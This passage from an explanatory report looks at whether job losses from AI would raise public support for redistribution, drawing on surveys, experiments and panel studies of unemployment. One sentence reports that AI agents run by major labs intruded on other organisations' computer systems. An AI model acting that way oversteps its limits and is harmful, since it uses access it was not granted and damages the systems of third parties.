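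Misplaced blame therefore seems to be only part of what keeps support for redistribution from rising. Voters who correctly blamed technology might want fewer tariffs, but Di Tella and Rodrik's result gives no reason to expect that they would want more income support instead.

People may find it easier to blame AI for job losses than to blame earlier machines. Hartley and colleagues list Amazon, Microsoft and IBM among the large companies that have cited AI as a reason for layoffs since 2025. An office worker can also try the software that might replace her, but she could still blame her managers for choosing to use it.

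Candidates may also gain less than expected from campaigning on automation. In a 2024 study by Borwein and colleagues, cited by Battiston and colleagues, candidates who promised to protect workers gained less support when the threat was automation or AI than when it was offshoring.

### Experiments with generative AI

Haslberger and colleagues let people try ChatGPT instead of telling them about it. In July 2023, they gave 1,041 working-age British adults three office tasks: improving an email about a workplace dispute, judging two opposing arguments and answering questions about a difficult text. They asked about half to use ChatGPT and the rest to work without it. All the participants already had ChatGPT accounts, though most used it less than once a week or never.

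The group that used ChatGPT was 7 to 10 percentage points less likely to see AI as a serious threat to humanity or to want the government to limit it. Haslberger and colleagues think using AI also made people more concerned about others who might lose out, which would explain why this group came to support social policy more without feeling more at risk.

The clearest increase was in support for government-funded training. The rise in support for a decent standard of living for the unemployed could more easily be due to chance. Among ChatGPT users, men's support for a decent standard of living for the unemployed rose by about 0.3 points on a five-point scale, while women's fell by about the same amount. Men were over-represented in the sample, so the two changes would roughly cancel out in a population with equal numbers of men and women.

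The University of St.Gallen's *Does AI change what people expect from government* (2025) points out that few workplaces relied on AI at the time of the experiment. As employers use it more, people may feel more at risk and start to respond out of self-interest.

Workers who see AI do their own job may react differently. Battiston and colleagues describe an unpublished 2025 experiment in which Anelli and co-authors showed workers videos of a language model performing the most frequent core task in their occupation. The videos affected support for an automation tax and AI regulation, but not for classic redistribution.

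Battiston and colleagues tested political messages using speeches by a fictional politician. An optimistic speech promised new jobs and higher productivity, a pessimistic one warned of job losses and worse working conditions, and a balanced one presented both possibilities. In a fourth group, which read no speech, 64% wanted politicians to intervene on automation and AI. The pessimistic speech raised this share by 6.7 percentage points, the balanced one raised it by 4.0, and the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6.

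All three speeches slightly raised support for redistribution, which here included minimum wages, basic income, lower taxes on labour and higher unemployment benefits. This support did not follow the message in the same way. In Italy the optimistic speech raised it by 4.1 points and the pessimistic one by 2.7, while in Germany the pessimistic speech had almost no effect. Thinking about the subject at all may have mattered more than what the politician said.

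None of the speeches changed how likely people thought they were to lose their own jobs. As in the British experiment, any change in policy preferences probably came from concern about workers in general.

Almost 43% of respondents said they would sign one of three petitions about AI, but only about 3% went on to sign one on Change.org. The pessimistic speech did not make people more willing to sign, and the other two speeches lowered the share willing to sign by about 3 percentage points.

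### From a few minutes to several years

About two months later, the researchers questioned 2,991 of the participants again. Those who had read different speeches no longer differed in their policy preferences. But the follow-up was too small to rule out a modest lasting effect. The margin of error for the difference between any two of the four groups is about 5 percentage points, so half of the original 6.7-point effect could have persisted undetected.

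Golin and Rauh's estimates give a rough idea of how far support for redistribution might rise if people stayed afraid. If AI raised every worker's perceived risk by 30 percentage points, the experiment implies that workers' support would rise by about 0.07 standard deviations (0.22 × 0.3), and the comparison between fearful and confident workers implies a rise of 0.26. If attitudes follow a bell curve and opinion starts evenly split, these are gains of about 3 and 10 percentage points among workers. Workers make up about 60% of American adults, so national support would rise by roughly 2 to 6 points if nobody else changed their mind. That could give a majority to a proposal that was already close to one, but not to a proposal with 40% support.

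These figures measure a reaction to fear among people who kept their wages throughout. In a real automation shock, people would hear about layoffs every week, know some of those laid off and listen to politicians argue about the cause. Repeated bad news might keep support for redistribution from fading, or people might get used to it. An experiment can show that worse news about their jobs leads some workers to want more redistribution, but not how many would still want it in the third year, after some had found new work and others had seen their taxes go up.

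## What people ask for: cash, jobs, training, taxes on AI firms or slower technology

Most Americans support help for workers who lose their jobs to AI, at least when AI companies would pay for it. If the companies paid, 70% or more would back training, job creation and larger unemployment benefits, and a smaller majority would back a universal basic income. When pollsters make people choose between jobs and cash, more choose jobs. Many also want the government to slow AI down, which could become an alternative to supporting the workers AI displaces.

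### Basic income in 2017 and 2019

In the autumn of 2017, Gallup and Northeastern University asked 3,297 American adults by mail about a basic income for workers who lose their jobs because of AI. The pollsters called it universal, although a payment for displaced workers is closer to unemployment benefit. Overall, 48% were in favour and 52% against, with support at 65% among Democrats and 28% among Republicans.

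When Gallup and Northeastern asked again between April and June 2019, 43% of Americans were in favour, compared with 77% of British adults and 75% of Canadians.

Support among Americans fell by 5 points in just over a year and a half, or about 3 points per year, but they had not necessarily turned against the idea. The 2019 survey was online and defined the scheme differently, as a yearly payment to every adult that would serve as income support for people who lose their jobs to AI. Some of the other answers changed too much for a real shift in opinion to be the likely cause. The share of American supporters willing to pay higher taxes for the scheme rose from 46% to 75%. In 2017, support was higher among people without a degree (51%) than among graduates (42%). In 2019, it was 54% among people with a bachelor's degree and 38% among those who had not studied beyond high school.

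The tax question also makes the three countries look more alike. Only 53% of British supporters and 49% of Canadian supporters would pay more tax. Multiplying the share who supported the scheme by the share of supporters who would pay more tax shows that about 41% of all adults in Britain, 37% in Canada and 32% in the United States both wanted the scheme and would help pay for it. Britain's lead over the United States is 34 points on support alone, but 9 points on this combined measure.

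These lower figures don't predict how people would vote, because people can support a scheme while wanting someone else to pay for it. In 2019, 75% of American supporters and about two-thirds of British and Canadian supporters thought the companies that gain most from AI should pay more tax to fund it.

### What Americans support in 2026

In July 2026, Data for Progress, a progressive think tank and polling firm, published polling on a tax on AI companies. Among voters, 74% supported using the tax to fund a training programme for displaced workers, 74% a job creation programme, 70% expanded unemployment insurance and 59% UBI.

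The Gallup and Data for Progress polls can't show whether support for basic income has risen since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Comparing the 59% with Gallup's figures gives a rise of 1.3 points per year since 2017, or 2.2 since 2019, but the difference could come entirely from the wording. Data for Progress said from the start that AI companies would pay, while Gallup asked about the scheme first and the taxes afterwards. Data for Progress also polled voters, not all adults.

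CSAIP's *What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy* (2026) covers 79 economic policies, from wage insurance to a national wealth fund. CSAIP is an advocacy group that develops policies for sharing the gains from AI. Its pollster, Blue Rose Research, gave respondents a very short argument for each policy and another against it. Respondents then had to support or oppose the policy, with no undecided option. Including opposing arguments usually lowers support for a proposal.

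After the arguments, 61 of the 79 policies had more supporters than opponents. For the twelve most popular, the gap was at least 40 points, so at least 70% were in favour. For 48 policies, the gap was at least 15 points, so at least about 58% were in favour.

Policies on jobs and training had clearly more support than the other three groups, which covered taxes, income support and the ownership or governance of AI companies. CSAIP also found strong support for compensating workers hit by automation and for strengthening the existing safety net. The tax and ownership proposals were the least familiar, which may have reduced support for them.

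Majorities supported 31 of the 48 policies that mention AI directly and, if CSAIP counted majorities the same way throughout, 30 of the 31 that don't. This gap gives no sign that presenting a benefit as a response to AI makes it more popular. It also doesn't prove that mentioning AI puts people off, because CSAIP included the general policies as a baseline, and some of them may have been popular for years.

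A payment to everyone is more popular when it is described as a share of AI companies' money. *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI*, a Verasight survey from June 2026, let about 1,000 adults tick as many of seven policy ideas as they liked. A tax on AI companies and data centres to fund a dividend for all Americans came first with 39.9%, followed by free retraining (37.3%), easier access to unemployment benefits (36.3%) and an end to tax breaks for data centres (35.9%). With a sample of this size, the order of these four could be due to chance. All the shares are below half because people tick fewer items on a list than they would approve one by one. Only 8.7% wanted policymakers to do nothing.

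According to The Next Web's *Most Americans now say the public should own half*, 69% of 1,690 adults in another Verasight survey supported making AI companies give 50% of their stock to a public wealth fund, as Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed in a bill. Opponents say the transfer would violate property rights and discourage investment. The article links the result to layoffs in the technology industry, but one survey can't show how fast opinion changed or whether layoffs changed it.

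This support for sharing profits seems to predate the 2026 layoffs. Ramamurti's *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work*, published in late 2025, reports a Blue Rose survey of 12,000 Americans who had imagined a world where AI and robots do almost all paid work. The most common view was that every citizen should own an equal share of the machines, and even more people wanted AI companies to share their profits with the public. Among Trump voters, too, more people favoured sharing than private ownership.

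The sponsors of these polls mostly want governments to redistribute more. Bharat Ramamurti was an economic adviser in the Biden White House. Blue Rose helps Democrats choose their messages, and has compared more than a thousand campaign-style videos by how much they raise support for the party. Sponsors can influence results by choosing which policies to ask about and how to describe them, even if they sample people fairly. An association of AI companies would probably mention higher prices or lost investment in its poll, and might well find lower support.

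### Jobs before cash

People can approve of a policy without wanting it most. *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis*, by Blue Rose Research, reports a March 2026 survey of 6,594 Americans on what the government should prioritise to protect people from job losses caused by AI. Creating good-paying jobs came first, at 54%, while 17% chose giving people money directly, 15% wanted no intervention, and the rest were unsure. Even among 2024 Kamala Harris voters, 21% chose money and 57% chose jobs.

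Some people outside the United States also prefer jobs to cash. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Built on Shared Knowledge* describes a survey of 1,041 people in 64 countries, who compared two societies in which AI does most tasks: one where everyone has a guaranteed job, and one where everyone has a guaranteed income and work is no longer central. Overall, 52% chose the jobs and 39% the income. The result was closer in North America, at 47% to 41%.

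Perrigo (2026) reported the survey for TIME in *People Want Jobs, Not UBI*. That headline overstates the result, since almost two in five participants chose a guaranteed income. The participants came from an online recruitment platform and weren't a representative sample of any country, and 67% of them were under 35. The sponsors, the Collective Intelligence Project and the Windfall Trust, are nonprofits that want AI's benefits to reach the people who need them most, so they had no obvious reason to want guaranteed income to lose.

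The share of people who choose cash depends heavily on the alternative.

| What people had to decide | Share for cash | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to support a UBI funded by a tax on AI companies | 59% | Data for Progress |
| Whether they prefer a society with guaranteed income or guaranteed jobs | 39% | Collective Intelligence Project |
| Whether government should prioritise direct payments, jobs or neither | 17% | Blue Rose Research |
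| What they want for their community if AI automates many jobs | 10% | Collective Intelligence Project |
| How a global fund of AI wealth should deliver its resources | 67% | Collective Intelligence Project |

The same people answered the questions in the last two rows. When asked what their community should get, 57% chose free public services such as health care and education, and cash came last. When asked how a global fund should deliver its resources, 67% wanted cash sent straight to individuals, and only 9% wanted government grants or better public services. The Collective Intelligence Project suspects that people want public services but don't trust public institutions to provide them. 56% of respondents distrusted their government, and corruption was the most common worry about a global fund.

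In both comparisons between jobs and income, the job was also the better offer. Blue Rose's respondents could choose "good-paying jobs" or enough money to meet their "basic needs". An accountant who has lost a comfortable salary would be better off with the job even if she disliked working. The jobs in the international survey came with shorter hours and better conditions. To find out whether people want work for its own sake, a pollster would have to offer the same income with and without the job.

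A government could also combine cash and jobs. An example video script from Blue Rose promises a new job to anyone who loses theirs to AI, with income protected up to $250,000. Wage insurance, a more modest combination, pays part of the difference when someone has to take a lower-paid job. Fortune (2026) reports support for wage insurance among workers in a Milken–Harris poll, and concludes that they want help getting through the transition more than money to stay out of work.

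The relevant result depends on who decides. Voters in a referendum on UBI choose between the proposal and the existing system, so the 59% is the better starting point. A legislature with money for one large programme has to rank its options, and would find more support for jobs.

### Would people take the money?

Jacobs surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India in June and July 2026. Workers were offered a guaranteed income of 60% of their current pay, with health care, pension and paid leave unchanged, if they quit their job. Each time someone refused, the offer rose by 10 percentage points, up to 120%.

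A slight majority agreed to leave for up to 80% of pay, and about three-quarters for up to 100%, but 20% still refused at 120%. That share was similar among low, middle and high earners, and only slightly higher in white-collar jobs (21%) than in blue-collar jobs (17%).

The theory behind the survey treats a job as a source of pay and of other things, such as purpose, company and status. In simplified form, the payment T that would make a worker willing to quit is

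T = M + V

Here M is her pay, and V is the dollar value of what else she gets from the job, minus what she would get from life outside it. A teacher who earns $50,000 a year and would give up work only for $60,000 a year has a V of $10,000. If the government replaced her full salary, she would still feel $10,000 a year worse off.

A sense of purpose seems to raise the price workers ask. Workers who mainly valued the work itself, for reasons such as learning or contributing to society, asked for the most of any group in Jacobs' survey. Counting those who refused every offer, their median price was 90% of pay, compared with 80% for workers who cared mainly about money and 70% for those who cared mainly about status.

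But for most people, V was zero or negative. Three-quarters accepted their current pay or less, so on this theory they would gain at least as much from life outside the job as they would lose. Attachment to work explains why a large minority would refuse cash, but it can't be the main reason Americans in the Blue Rose poll preferred jobs to cash by three to one.

Jacobs' results may make people look less attached to work than they are, because agreeing to quit one job doesn't mean giving up work altogether. Of the status-driven workers, 55% said they would continue formal work, for example by starting a business or looking for another job. Someone with that plan could accept 60% of her pay to quit and expect to earn more than before.

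Other features of the survey could make people look more attached to their jobs than they are. Some who refused may have expected a pay rise or doubted that any government would keep up the payments for life. In India, 29% refused every offer, compared with 16% to 18% in the other three countries, and the Indian sample was mostly urban, white-collar and university-educated. Google DeepMind, which supported the survey, develops the kind of AI that could replace these jobs.

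The offers in Jacobs' survey were also much larger than most basic income proposals. Jerusalem Demsas, editor of The Argument, an American magazine that runs its own polls, notes that UBI could mean $50,000 a year or $15,000. For a worker earning $50,000, $15,000 would replace 30% of her pay, half the lowest offer in the survey. She could prefer a guaranteed job simply because she couldn't pay her bills on that amount.

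Some people oppose guaranteed income because of what they think others would do with it. In the international survey, several participants who chose guaranteed jobs predicted that a guaranteed income would lead to laziness, drinking and crime. Agreement that it would breed laziness and corruption ranged from 10% among Buddhist participants to 75% in Indonesia. A voter who would happily take the money may still vote against giving it to her neighbours. Jacobs' results could strengthen her objection, since few people would be left to tax if three-quarters of workers quit.

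People also differ over why anyone should get a share of AI's profits. In the international survey, 46% said that AI's benefits should be shared because it is built on shared human knowledge, and 32% because it displaces workers. The first reason supports paying everyone, including people who keep their jobs, while the second supports paying only those who lose them. In Europe, the second reason was slightly more common than the first, by 41% to 39%. The idea of shared knowledge may explain why the dividend did well in Verasight's list, since a dividend makes the cash look like something people already own.

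Nearly all these answers come from people comparing cash with a job, a choice that someone who has lost their job may not have. Workers in Jacobs' survey who thought AI was more likely to replace them already accepted lower cash offers, by 2 to 4 percentage points of pay for each standard deviation of perceived risk. This fits the idea that cash becomes more attractive when a job looks less secure, although pessimistic people might both expect to be replaced and accept less for other reasons.

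### Slowing AI down instead

Some people would rather keep their job than receive compensation for losing it. Hendrix (2026) compared five national polls from 2026 in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*. In these polls, 55% to 77% of American adults thought AI was moving too fast or should slow down. The pollsters worded the question differently, so the range doesn't show a trend. Democrats were more worried than Republicans.

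Few people want to stop AI altogether. Only 17.7% selected a ban from Verasight's list of options. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a September 2026 poll, Americans preferred slowing AI down. They were optimistic about scientific advances from AI but worried about jobs.

Regulation has support in both parties, whereas most Republicans opposed a basic income in Gallup's 2017 survey. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact*, 65% of respondents to a representative survey thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans. Millman (2026), in *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI*, found that people in both parties also distrust large technology companies.

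Slower technology appeals to voters partly because its advantages are easier to see than its drawbacks. Workers keep their jobs and full pay, and nobody's taxes have to rise to fund benefits. Voters are less likely to notice medicines that arrive later or prices that fall less.

Some of the demand for regulation comes from concerns other than jobs. Before the autumn polls, AI agents run by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had intruded on other organisations' computer systems, so people who want more regulation may be thinking about security. They may also be thinking about a data centre that a company plans to build near their home.

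It is also unclear whether people see regulation as a replacement for income support. When pollsters ask about each separately, the same person can say yes to both. To find out, researchers would need to tell some people that the government has already restricted AI at work, then ask everyone how much help they want for those who lose their jobs. If the people who were told wanted less help, governments could satisfy much of the public with rules that save few jobs, just as a tariff can appeal to a worker who lost his job to a robot.

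The Trump administration has rejected calls for a slowdown, Hendrix notes, so Americans who want one are unlikely to get it from the White House for now. Some might turn to compensation instead, or they might keep demanding a slowdown while the layoffs continue.

### Which policies have a majority

The third premise, that people want income support rather than something else, is therefore only partly true. In the Data for Progress poll, a large majority already supports expanded unemployment insurance if AI companies pay for it, so a government could act on that without waiting for opinion to shift. Support could fall by 19 points and still be a majority, compared with only 8 points for UBI on the same terms.

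Opponents would try to reduce support for a tax on AI companies by asking whether it could raise enough money. Giving $20,000 a year to a tenth of American workers, 16.4 million people, would cost $328 billion a year. AI companies that had replaced so many workers might be profitable enough to pay that, but they could also pass the tax on to their customers or move their profits abroad. Opponents would then warn voters that they might have to pay part of the cost.

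A basic income that people pay for through their own taxes starts with much less support. The closest measure is from 2019, when 32% of Americans both supported a basic income and said they would pay higher taxes for it. If that share is still about the same, support would have to rise by 18 points to reach half, or 6 points per year over three years of job losses.

Large job losses could change opinion faster than these polls suggest. The Argument found that voters would support far-reaching measures, such as a jobs guarantee or UBI, if AI caused widespread harm. Lakshya Jain, who runs the magazine's polling, compares this with abortion. Polls showed that ending the constitutional right to abortion was unpopular, but they didn't show how badly it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court ended that right in 2022.

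People are also not very good at reporting their worries about the future. In Blue Rose's March survey, 56% were concerned that they or a family member would lose a job to AI within a year, but only 52% were concerned that this would happen for any reason, even though anyone with the first worry should also have the second. Mentioning AI seems to have made people think of the danger, and months of layoffs might do so more strongly.

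If governments follow the polls, they may start with training and job creation. Both help only people who end up with a job. Ramamurti notes that American retraining programs for workers displaced by trade have a poor record, and would do even worse if private employers had fewer jobs to offer. He prefers a jobs guarantee, but a government would need time to find useful work for millions of people. Until then, those people would need unemployment benefits, which voters already support but seldom rank first.

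## What losing a job does to a person's views, and how long it lasts

Losing a job makes many people more supportive of help for the unemployed, but findings differ on how long this lasts. In an American study the change faded once people found work, while in a Dutch study it lasted. One German study found no change. Recessions seem to have a more lasting effect on people who live through them in early adulthood.

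### Why researchers follow the same people

Unemployed people want more government spending on the unemployed than other people do. Wehl (2021), in *Unemployment and Labour Market Policy Attitudes*, accepts that this difference exists but asks whether unemployment causes it. For example, growing up in a poorer family could make people more likely to lose a job and also more likely to support help for the unemployed, even before they are ever out of work.

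A panel survey can check this because it has each person's answers from before the job loss. Suppose it finds the following support for higher unemployment benefits (the figures are invented):

| | Before | After | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who lose their jobs | 62% | 70% | +8 |
| People who keep their jobs | 47% | 50% | +3 |

Support for redistribution rose by 8 points among people who lost their jobs. It also rose by 3 points among people who kept theirs, perhaps because of news about the recession, so the estimated effect of losing a job is 8 − 3 = 5 points. A single survey taken afterwards could make the effect look larger, because it would show a 20-point gap between the two groups, 15 points of which existed before anyone lost a job.

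This method removes the influence of anything about a person that stays the same, such as upbringing, but not the influence of other things that change at the same time as the job loss. If a man's marriage breaks up in the year he loses his job, researchers can't tell from the survey which event changed his views.

The two groups' views may also have been diverging before the layoffs. If support was growing by 2 points a year faster among the future job losers, and the surveys were two years apart, 4 of the 5 points would have appeared without any layoffs. In her work on left-right ideology, Wehl deals with this by estimating a separate trend for each person and checking whether unemployment makes them depart from it. This method requires at least three answers from each person, so it doesn't work with short panels.

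Other problems can hide a real effect. Workers who hear rumours of layoffs may start to want higher benefits months before they lose their jobs, which makes the "before" figure too high and the measured change too small. This could be a particular problem with AI, since many workers already expect it to threaten their jobs. People who lose their jobs may also move house and drop out of the survey, and those hardest hit may be the most likely to drop out.

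Even large panel surveys contain few people who lose a job. If 5% of 3,000 respondents do, the estimate of how their support for redistribution changes is based on 150 people. If their answers were moderately consistent from one survey to the next (a correlation of 0.5), the margin of error for that change would be about 8 percentage points either way, so a study of this size could easily miss a true effect of 5 points.

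### Americans in the Great Recession

In *Explaining Social Policy Preferences*, Margalit (2013) followed a national sample of Americans for four years, starting before the 2008 financial crisis. He repeatedly asked them about their work and political views, so he could compare what the same person thought about welfare spending before losing a job, while out of work and after finding a new one.

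Economic hardship made people more supportive of welfare spending, and losing a job had an especially large effect. But the added support was short-lived and faded as people's employment improved. Margalit (2013) wrote in a summary for a London School of Economics blog that it faded soon after they found new work.

Job loss changed Republicans' views much more than Democrats', which brought the two groups closer together. Margalit found that this difference could not be explained by a ceiling effect alone, in which Democrats who already give the most supportive answer on the questionnaire can't move any further.

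Margalit found that losing a job changed people's views more on the right than on the left. This is surprising if people's politics limit how they react to hardship. Wehl asks whether unemployment changes people's views more when their self-interest and existing politics point the same way, which would suggest a larger change on the left. Perhaps Democrats already had principled reasons to support welfare, so losing a job added little, while for many Republicans it was the first reason they had. A reason that depends on being out of work would also disappear when they found a job, which is consistent with the change fading over time.

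The difference between the parties could matter a great deal while it lasts. Republicans have been much less supportive than Democrats of a basic income for workers displaced by AI, so new supporters on the right could make it easier for a bill to win votes from both parties. But a Republican who loses his job in January 2027 and finds another that autumn may have returned to his old views by the election in November 2028.

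### A lasting change in the Netherlands

*How Unemployment Experience Affects Support for the Welfare State* (Naumann, Buss and Bähr, 2016) uses a Dutch internet panel from 2008 to 2013. As in the United States, people who lost their jobs became more supportive of public unemployment benefits. But they did not return to their earlier views when they found work again.

People who lost their jobs did not change their support for public pensions and health care. Naumann and colleagues see this as a sign of self-interest, because someone who has just lost a job needs unemployment benefits right away but needs a pension or an operation about as much as before. It also makes it less likely that job loss made people more supportive of the welfare state in general.

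A later German study by one of the same researchers (Naumann 2023) followed people through job loss and found no effect on their support for the welfare state, either in the year they lost their job or in the three years afterwards. Naumann points out that his result differs from most published studies. Journals tend to prefer studies that find an effect, so the published results may overstate the influence of job loss.

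During the pandemic, however, losing a job changed people's views in Germany. Zola (2024), in *COVID-19 Labor Market Protection and Support for the Welfare State*, used repeated interviews with the same Germans to separate the effect of losing a job from changes that affected everyone. Support for protecting the unemployed rose overall when the pandemic began, and rose significantly more among people who lost their jobs.

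### Why most people's views barely move

O'Grady (2017), in *How do Economic Circumstances Determine Preferences*, argues that people's views on redistribution are mostly settled early in life by their first experiences of work and by their family, which passes on both its politics and its economic position. After that, only large changes in their circumstances give people enough information and motive to reconsider. O'Grady found support for this theory in data from the Swiss Household Panel, which interviews the same people year after year.

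If changes in income rarely change people's views on redistribution, something else must explain why poorer people favour it more than richer people do. O'Grady argues that left-wing parents tend to be poorer, and that their children often stay poor and keep their parents' views. Some people also suffer lasting shocks, which can change their views for good. Together, the two processes would link income with support for redistribution, even though most people never adjust their views to their pay.

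This explanation could also apply to the European finding that office clerks are more likely than managers to support redistribution. If clerks learned their views at home, software that makes their jobs less secure may do little to change those views.

It also weakens the case that support will grow as AI makes incomes more unequal. O'Grady concludes that greater inequality may not raise overall support for redistribution, because people whose incomes gradually fall behind don't necessarily reconsider their views. A bookkeeper whose pay rises by 1% less than prices each year might never have a reason to reconsider hers, whereas losing her job would give her one immediately.

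### What could explain the different results

The Dutch panel ran for at least as long as the American one, so the length of the studies doesn't explain why the effect faded in the United States but lasted in the Netherlands. But the number of years after re-employment matters more than the total. If someone in a four-year study loses a job in the second year and finds one in the third, researchers have only about a year to see whether her views change back.

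The survey questions better explain the difference. Margalit's question was about welfare spending, and many Americans associate "welfare" with aid to the poor. A worker who gets her old salary back may not expect to need such aid again. But she could lose her new job too, and then she would want unemployment benefits. It would make sense for her to keep supporting those benefits, as the Dutch workers did, even if she lost interest in welfare.

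The insurance model from earlier gives the same prediction. While a worker is unemployed, she pays no tax on wages and wants the benefit to be as high as possible. Once she finds a job, she wants to pay less again, but because she has been laid off once, she may now put her risk at 8% instead of 5% and prefer a tax rate to match. Her support would then drop sharply from its peak but stay above where it started. A survey could therefore find either fading or a lasting change, depending on whether it compared her new views with those she held while unemployed or before the layoff.

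The two German results may also differ because the studies measured different outcomes. Zola asked about protection for the unemployed, while Naumann looked at support for the welfare state, which includes programmes that a laid-off worker has no new reason to want. Chance could have played a part too, since few people lose a job in most panels.

A third possible explanation is how much people lose, which O'Grady's theory suggests should matter. Unemployment benefits replace less of a typical wage in the United States than in Germany or the Netherlands, so Americans usually lose more income when they are laid off. That could help explain why Margalit found a large effect and Naumann found none, but not why the effect lasted in the Netherlands, where laid-off workers are relatively well protected.

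The evidence for the fourth premise, that losing a job changes a person's views lastingly, is strongest for views on unemployment benefits and weaker for views on redistribution in general. Most Americans already support expanding unemployment insurance if AI companies pay for it. Basic income has a greater need for new supporters, but a round of layoffs is less likely to win it permanent ones.

### Growing up in a recession

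People's views are usually hard to change, but young adults may be an exception. Political scientists often call ages 18 to 25 the "impressionable years" because many people that age have not yet formed firm political views.

Giuliano and Spilimbergo (2014), in *Growing up in a Recession*, found that Americans who had lived through a recession as young adults were more likely to support government redistribution later in life. They were also more likely to believe that success depends on luck rather than effort, and tended to vote for left-wing parties. They had all lived in a region with a bad economy, but had not necessarily lost a job themselves.

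Comparing regions is important because age, birth year and survey year are linked. Someone aged 60 in 2010 was born in 1950, so if she favours redistribution, the cause could be her age, her generation or the mood of 2010. Giuliano and Spilimbergo used almost four decades of answers to the General Social Survey, a survey of American adults, to compare people who came of age in regions with different economic histories. Two people born in 1960 are always the same age in the same survey, but only one of them may have started work in a region with a severe recession.

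The researchers also used a survey that followed members of the American high school class of 1972. They were nearly all the same age, so differences between them can't be due to age or generation. Data from 37 countries that had suffered economic disasters at different times gave similar results.

This design avoids one weakness of studies of job loss, since a young person's politics can't cause a regional recession. But regions with deep recessions may differ in other ways. If they have more factories and stronger unions, for example, young people there may hear more arguments for redistribution even when the economy is strong.

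Later work suggests that the effect depends on how well the state protects people at the time. Hansen and Stutzer (2021), in *Experiencing Booms and Busts in the Welfare State and Support for Redistribution*, studied people across Europe who had lived through high unemployment between the ages of 18 and 25. Those who had lived through it when unemployment benefits were low later favoured redistribution more and placed themselves further to the left.

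One reading is that young people come to favor redistribution when they see the state fail to help. Someone who sees her friends run out of money may conclude that benefits should be higher, but she has less reason to if they can get by on their benefits. If so, a government that responds slowly to AI layoffs could create lasting supporters of redistribution, but only because it had left many people without help.

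A lasting change among the young would still change national opinion slowly. People aged 18 to 25 make up roughly an eighth of American adults. If a severe downturn raised support in this group by 8 points, national support would rise by about 1 point. Each further year of crisis would add the people who had just turned 18, about 1.5% of adults, and raise national support by another 0.12 points. At that rate, gaining another point would take about eight years.

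It is also unclear whether AI has started this process. So far it seems mainly to have slowed hiring in exposed occupations, whereas the formative-years studies measured the effects of bad economies that hurt almost everyone. If a graduate can't find work but her friends in nursing and construction can, she may blame her choice of degree rather than the economy.

### How quickly the effect could fade

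Suppose that losing a job raises support for income support by 20 percentage points among the people affected, and that this rise halves every year once they find work. After n years in a new job, the remaining effect is

20 × 0.5ⁿ

Suppose, for illustration, that losing a job raises support for redistribution by 20 points, and that this rise halves each year once people find new work. It would be 10 points after one year, 5 after two and 2.5 after three. Little of the rise may therefore be left by the time a law comes to a vote. If a referendum took place two years after most people had found new jobs, three-quarters of the original rise would be gone.

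In Margalit's study, people's support faded after they returned to work, so how long they are unemployed matters as much as how quickly their support fades afterwards. The table shows the average effect among everyone laid off at the same time, under three assumptions about how quickly they find comparable work.

| Years since the layoffs | Everyone finds work at once | Half of those still out of work find it each year | A fifth of those still out of work find it each year |
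|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 points | 20 points | 20 points |
| 2 | 5 points | 15 points | 18 points |
| 3 | 2.5 points | 10 points | 15 points |
| 5 | 0.6 points | 4 points | 11 points |

People in the last two columns find work at the end of each year, so their average has not started to fall after the first year.

### If displaced workers never get comparable jobs

No panel study has yet followed workers through a permanent loss of demand for their work caused by AI. Predictions of how such a loss would affect their views therefore rely on evidence from people who lost jobs for other reasons, most of whom could expect to work again.

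If support fades because people return to work, it should last much longer among people who don't. O'Grady's theory also suggests this, because permanently losing an occupation is the kind of large, lasting change that gives people a reason to reconsider their views. A translator who has been out of work for four years has a strong reason to keep wanting income support, whatever her politics were before.

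Many displaced workers would probably find lower-paid jobs, and it is harder to predict how their views would change. A paralegal who ends up delivering parcels for half her old salary might go on supporting help for displaced workers because she still feels the loss, or she might come to resent paying tax from a small wage to support people who are not working. People who lose a job in a recession also often take lower-paid work, yet the effect in Margalit's study still faded. Having any job may therefore matter more to people's views than regaining their old income.

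Permanent displacement could also change which policies people want. Someone whose unemployment benefits had run out would gain little from an increase in those benefits and would have more reason to want a basic income or a guaranteed job. This would fit the greater support for basic income among unemployed Europeans.

Even if displaced workers permanently became more supportive of redistribution, that alone would change national opinion only slightly. If a tenth of American workers became 20 points more supportive, national support would rise by about 1.2 points.

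## How far national opinion moved in the Depression, the 2008 recession and the pandemic

A large rise in national support for redistribution would have to come mostly from people who keep their jobs. Neither the 2008 recession nor the pandemic produced one. American support for helping the needy fell after 2008, and hostility to benefits in Britain fell by only about two percentage points during the pandemic. In the 1930s most Americans wanted old-age pensions, but regular polling began only in 1935, so nobody knows how many wanted them before the Depression.

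### How fast opinion normally changes

*The Rational Public* (1992), by the political scientists Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro, covers 1,128 policy questions that American pollsters had asked in identical words at least twice since 1935. On 58% of them, opinion showed no significant change, which in practice meant no change of about 6 percentage points or more. Nearly half of the significant changes were smaller than 10 points. Abrupt changes, which Page and Shapiro defined as those running at 10 points per year or more, were more common in foreign policy, where a war can start suddenly, than in domestic policy.

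Results from the General Social Survey are similar. Of 137 questions that it repeated over about 15 years, a third showed no change beyond chance. Where opinion moved steadily in one direction, the change averaged 1.1 points per year, and only 6% of these trends exceeded 2.5.

At the average speed, a proposal with 45% support would take four and a half years to reach 50%. Reaching it within three years would require a gain of 1.7 points per year, which is quick but not unusual. A basic income that people pay for through their own taxes would need 6 points per year. Almost no steady trend comes close to that, so it would take a crisis that changes opinion much faster than usual.

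### Why support can fall after help arrives

Wlezien, in *The Public as Thermostat*, compares voters to the device that switches off the heating once a room is warm enough. In symbols,

R = P* − P

P* is the amount of a policy that the public prefers, and P is the amount it already has. Pollsters measure R, the relative preference, when they ask whether the government should do more or less.

Suppose the weekly unemployment benefit is $400, and the benefit levels voters want form a bell curve with a mean of $400 and a standard deviation of $100. Layoffs then raise every voter's preferred benefit by $50, and the government responds by temporarily raising the actual benefit to $500.

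| | Average preferred benefit (P*) | Actual benefit (P) | R | Share wanting more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the layoffs | $400 | $400 | 0 | 50% |
| After the layoffs | $450 | $400 | +$50 | 69% |
| After the increase | $450 | $500 | −$50 | 31% |
| After the increase expires | $450 | $400 | +$50 | 69% |

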